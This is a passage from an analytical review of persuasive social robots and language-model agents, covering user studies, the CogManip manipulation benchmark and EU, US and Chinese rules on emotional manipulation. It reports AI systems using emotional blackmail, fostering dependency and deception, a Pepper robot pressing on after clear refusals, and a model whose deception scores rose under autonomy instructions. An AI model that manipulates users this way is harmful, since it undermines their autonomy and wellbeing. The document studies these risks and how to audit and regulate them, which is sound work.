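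Studies of real robots seldom last long enough to measure later use. In *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that encouraged healthy behavior, such as exercising, eating better and taking medicine. Fourteen of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies consisted of a single meeting. Researchers usually measured outcomes such as exercise, water intake or motivation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues do not report how many studies also looked for adverse effects, but they urge researchers to do so and give psychological reactance as an example.

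Nearly all of these robots were encouraging, and only two studies used one that scolded or taunted people. The review suggests trying harsher methods, such as fear appeals and punishment, because these can work for goals such as quitting smoking. It also warns that repeated criticism could leave people feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised. Unless researchers measure those feelings, they will judge a robot that bullies people into exercising to be successful.

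### Robots that make up their own tactics

An auditor can read every line a scripted robot can say before anyone buys it. A robot that runs on a language model has no complete list of lines, and its instructions don't reliably predict what it will say. Pepper, for example, was instructed to keep up its persuasion without compromise. It kept going after one participant clearly refused twice, but it stopped trying to persuade two others even though they had asked for its opinion.

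The 12 participants followed 22 of Pepper's 36 suggestions, but the robot may not have caused all of those changes. It always argued for whatever the person had given least to, and someone who looks again at a meal with very few vegetables may well add some without a robot's help. Nobody got a second chance to decide without hearing a suggestion, so there is no baseline for comparison.

In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) propose a model in which a generative social agent's knowledge of itself, the user and the situation shapes how it tries to persuade, which in turn shapes how the user responds. Because the agent's words vary between conversations, the researchers recommend keeping transcripts and checking how consistently it behaves, for example by comparing the length and vocabulary of its messages.

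In a first test, 113 people made decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment with a chat agent. The agent was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the topic, but giving it an assertive personality made no significant difference. The test had limited statistical power and involved no robot, so it doesn't rule out an effect of personality.

If the model is right, a home robot gets better at pressuring a family as it gets to know them. It can say "You promised your daughter you would walk every day" only if it knows about the daughter and the promise. An audit that tests only new robots, or only new accounts on a companion app, would miss this. Companies could limit what a robot remembers about people's relationships, or stop it from using those memories to respond to a refusal. But taking away too much information can make recommendations less reliable, because agents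 that knew little about the topic sometimes made them up.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Testing a language model on thousands of people is slow, so researchers also use other models to play the users. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, such as choosing a product or confiding in the assistant about a personal problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played a user with particular weaknesses and habits. After four rounds of conversation, another copy of GPT-4o scored the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, including emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency.

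Both strategies appeared mainly in the later rounds, so an auditor who stops after the robot's first reply could miss most of the emotional pressure.

Emotional blackmail was rare, with an average score below 1, but it had the strongest association with the simulated users giving in (a correlation of −.81 with their resistance). Akbulut and colleagues found the opposite with real people, who were less likely to take the model's side in conversations with guilt appeals. The two studies define their tactics differently, and both results are correlations. Still, the study of real people is better evidence of whether people give in, because a language model told to play someone vulnerable may give in to suit the part. Akbulut and colleagues also found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones.

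Yue and colleagues had the judge read the models' private reasoning as well as their replies, so the scores also cover more than users would have noticed. Reading the reasoning helps to reveal hidden plans, but it can raise the score of a model that said nothing manipulative. Each situation also included an instruction, visible only to the assistant, that set the assistant's main objective, so a high score may partly reflect that objective.

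In a further experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer the user towards an outcome, keep the conversation going or increase dependence. Its average score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Changing the instructions in the same ways had almost no effect on how well users resisted GPT-5.4. A good score for the underlying model may not carry over to the finished robot, so an auditor should test the robot with the company's own instructions.

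Benchmarks are most useful for finding suspicious replies with little effort, but testing whether those replies work on people requires human participants.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of weaknesses such as age or disability. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only to practices that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The European Commission's guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. A robot could legally use guilt to get someone to move a suitcase, but probably not to get a confused man's savings.

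European consumer law is stricter in places. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids a trader to tell customers that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. This guilt appeal is banned even without proof that it caused harm. The directive also forbids salespeople to ignore a customer's request to leave the house. Neither rule clearly covers a robot that begs its owner to renew a subscription, since the robot isn't the trader and is already kept in the home, but the directive's general ban on aggressive selling might apply.

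In the United States, New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares them with a draft of China's rules and concludes that the American approach leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. That description is a little too narrow, because both laws also have rules about telling users that the companion isn't human. But neither law would stop a robot that says it is a robot from also saying it will be sad if the user leaves.

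China's rules go furthest. Since 15 July 2026, they have applied to AI services for the public that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) lists six kinds of banned practice. Providers must not induce emotional dependency, harm users' dignity and mental health through verbal abuse, or use "emotional manipulation or other means" to induce unreasonable decisions.

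A companion robot that pleads with its owner to buy something useless would probably break these rules. One that uses guilt to get a patient to take a pill might not, because taking the pill may be reasonable. A station cleaning robot can probably order travellers about without breaking the rules, because it offers no sustained emotional interaction. China also issued standards for humanoid robots in 2026, but these deal with physical safety and responsibility, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). A robot that bullies people without touching them might therefore not be covered by either the rules or the standards.

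The table gives a likely reading of each set of rules.

| Rules | Guilt appeal | Insistence | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | Rarely, for example if it exploits a vulnerable person and significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely, though other laws may apply |
| New York and California companion laws | Not as such | Not as such | Not as such |
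| China's rules on humanlike AI | Yes, if a companion robot uses it to induce dependency or an unreasonable decision | Perhaps, as "other means" of inducing an unreasonable decision | Probably, if it is abusive or induces an unreasonable decision |

China's rules also require providers to assess a service's safety before launching it and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. As part of the assessment, a regulator could ask to see what a robot says when users refuse its requests.

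The December 2025 draft of these rules had a requirement that would be particularly useful for robots. 智通財經's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025) reports that the draft required providers of emotional support to offer an easy way out, not to prevent users from leaving, and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by button or keyword. An inspector can check this by timing how long a robot takes to stop, without having to judge whether its sad face is manipulative.

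### What a limit should depend on

Lawmakers can limit pressure from robots according to the tactic used, the harm caused or whose interest the pressure serves. Limits on tactics are the easiest to enforce before a robot goes on sale, because testers can observe its behaviour but not the people it may later harm. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that trying to get round someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails.

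Words that are manipulative in one setting can be fair in another. Reminding a patient of a promise to his daughter may help him do what he wants to do. A robot may also replace a banned tactic with a less obvious one. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect users' autonomy, emotional blackmail fell, but its scores for obscuring information and tactical deception rose. They suggest the increases may only reflect cautious wording, but a regulator would want to check.

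A limit that depends on harm permits such harmless reminders, but it could also miss a robot model that wastes one minute a day in each of a million homes. That adds up to nearly 17,000 hours a day, though nobody is seriously harmed. Good evidence of serious harm will also be scarce, because researchers can't ethically cause it in an experiment.

It seems important to ask who benefits when a robot deceives someone. Berzuk and colleagues describe a classification of robot deception that separates lies that benefit the robot from lies that benefit the person deceived. They object that a robot has no self and so can't act in its own interest. This is a good reason to ask how the company benefits instead. If a robot says it is lonely and its owner stays, the company may sell another month's subscription.

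Berzuk and colleagues compare companies that make social robots with bars. A bar earns more when its customers drink more, but drinking makes them less able to look after themselves, so the law gives the bar a duty to protect them. A company whose robot gets people to lower their guard could be in the same position. Telling customers about the robot's methods would not be enough, because people may respond to it socially even when they know how it works.

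Judging a robot by whose interests it serves is difficult because interests overlap and every company will say that its robot helps people. A hospital that wants patients to take their pills on time is thinking of their health, and perhaps also of its staffing costs.

The most workable rule would probably ban a few tactics outright and make companies justify the rest. There is little reason to let a household robot threaten its owner or claim to be afraid. If a company profits when people give in to other kinds of pressure, it should have to show, with an audit like the one above, that the pressure also benefits those people. The size of the penalty could then depend on the harm done.

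A strict ban on robots claiming feelings they don't have would rule out "It would make me happy if you could stand up", which kept people standing longer than health reasons did. Designers could try a true statement instead, such as "Your physiotherapist would be pleased", and test whether it works as well.

Some design limits don't require judging motives. A robot could ask once, give one reason if the person refuses, and accept a second refusal. It could speak again if it had new information, such as that the floor is wet. It should also record what it said after each refusal, so that an auditor doesn't have to rely on people's memories.

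### When pressure may be justified

In a building fire, few people would want a robot to ask politely, give a reason and accept a second refusal. An order such as "Leave by this door now!" is quicker, and almost everyone who hears it already wants to get out alive, so the robot is helping them do what they want. Any annoyance the order causes matters less than their escape.

Commands can make people follow a robot even when it is wrong. Berzuk and colleagues cite one study in which a robot led people to take a wrong turn in an evacuation scenario and another in which people poured orange juice over a plant because a robot told them to.

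We can work out how reliable the robot needs to be. Suppose a command raises the share of people who follow the robot from *c*₀ to *c*₁. The robot is right with probability *p*. Following it gains a person *B* when it is right and costs them *L* when it is wrong. The average gain per person from commanding instead of asking is

(*c*₁ − *c*₀) × [*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*],

which is positive only if

*p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

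If a wrong turn does four times as much harm as a right turn prevents, the robot must be right more than 80 per cent of the time for its commands to do more good than harm. This threshold doesn't depend on *c*₁ − *c*₀, the effect of the command on compliance. A more forceful command makes a robot above the threshold more useful and one below it more dangerous.

This calculation assumes that people are as likely to obey a wrong command as a right one. In practice, some would see smoke ahead and turn back. A robot that shouts may leave them less time to look, so it should give its reason with the order, as in "Leave by this door, the stairs are on fire!" The fire service should also approve the robot's commands and the conditions for using them, so that a company can't use emergency commands for its own convenience.

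Medication is a harder case, because there is usually time to talk and the patient may have good reasons for refusing. A man who has forgotten his pill needs a reminder, but if he has stopped taking it because it makes him dizzy, he needs a doctor. A robot that makes him feel guilty might get him to take the pill without telling anyone about the dizziness. He might also switch the robot off, and then it couldn't call for help if he fell.

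The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, if it follows medical standards. This is sensible, since physiotherapists sometimes need to press tired patients to continue. But human physiotherapists can see when a patient is in pain, and they answer to a professional body if they push too hard. A robot's maker should have to show that the robot can recognise when to stop.

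Patients could also agree to pressure in advance. A woman who knows that she skips her exercises might ask her robot to nag her, much as people ask friends to stop them smoking. Much of the objection to the pressure would no longer apply, because she would be choosing it herself. But when she later says "leave me alone", the robot can't tell whether this is the laziness she warned it about or a real change of mind. Berzuk and colleagues' doubts about consent apply here too, because she may not have known beforehand how hard it would be to refuse.

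Limits she sets herself would help. She could allow two reminders a day, rule out guilt and threats, and keep a phrase that always makes the robot stop. If she used the phrase several days in a row, the robot could offer to contact her nurse, who could ask her why.
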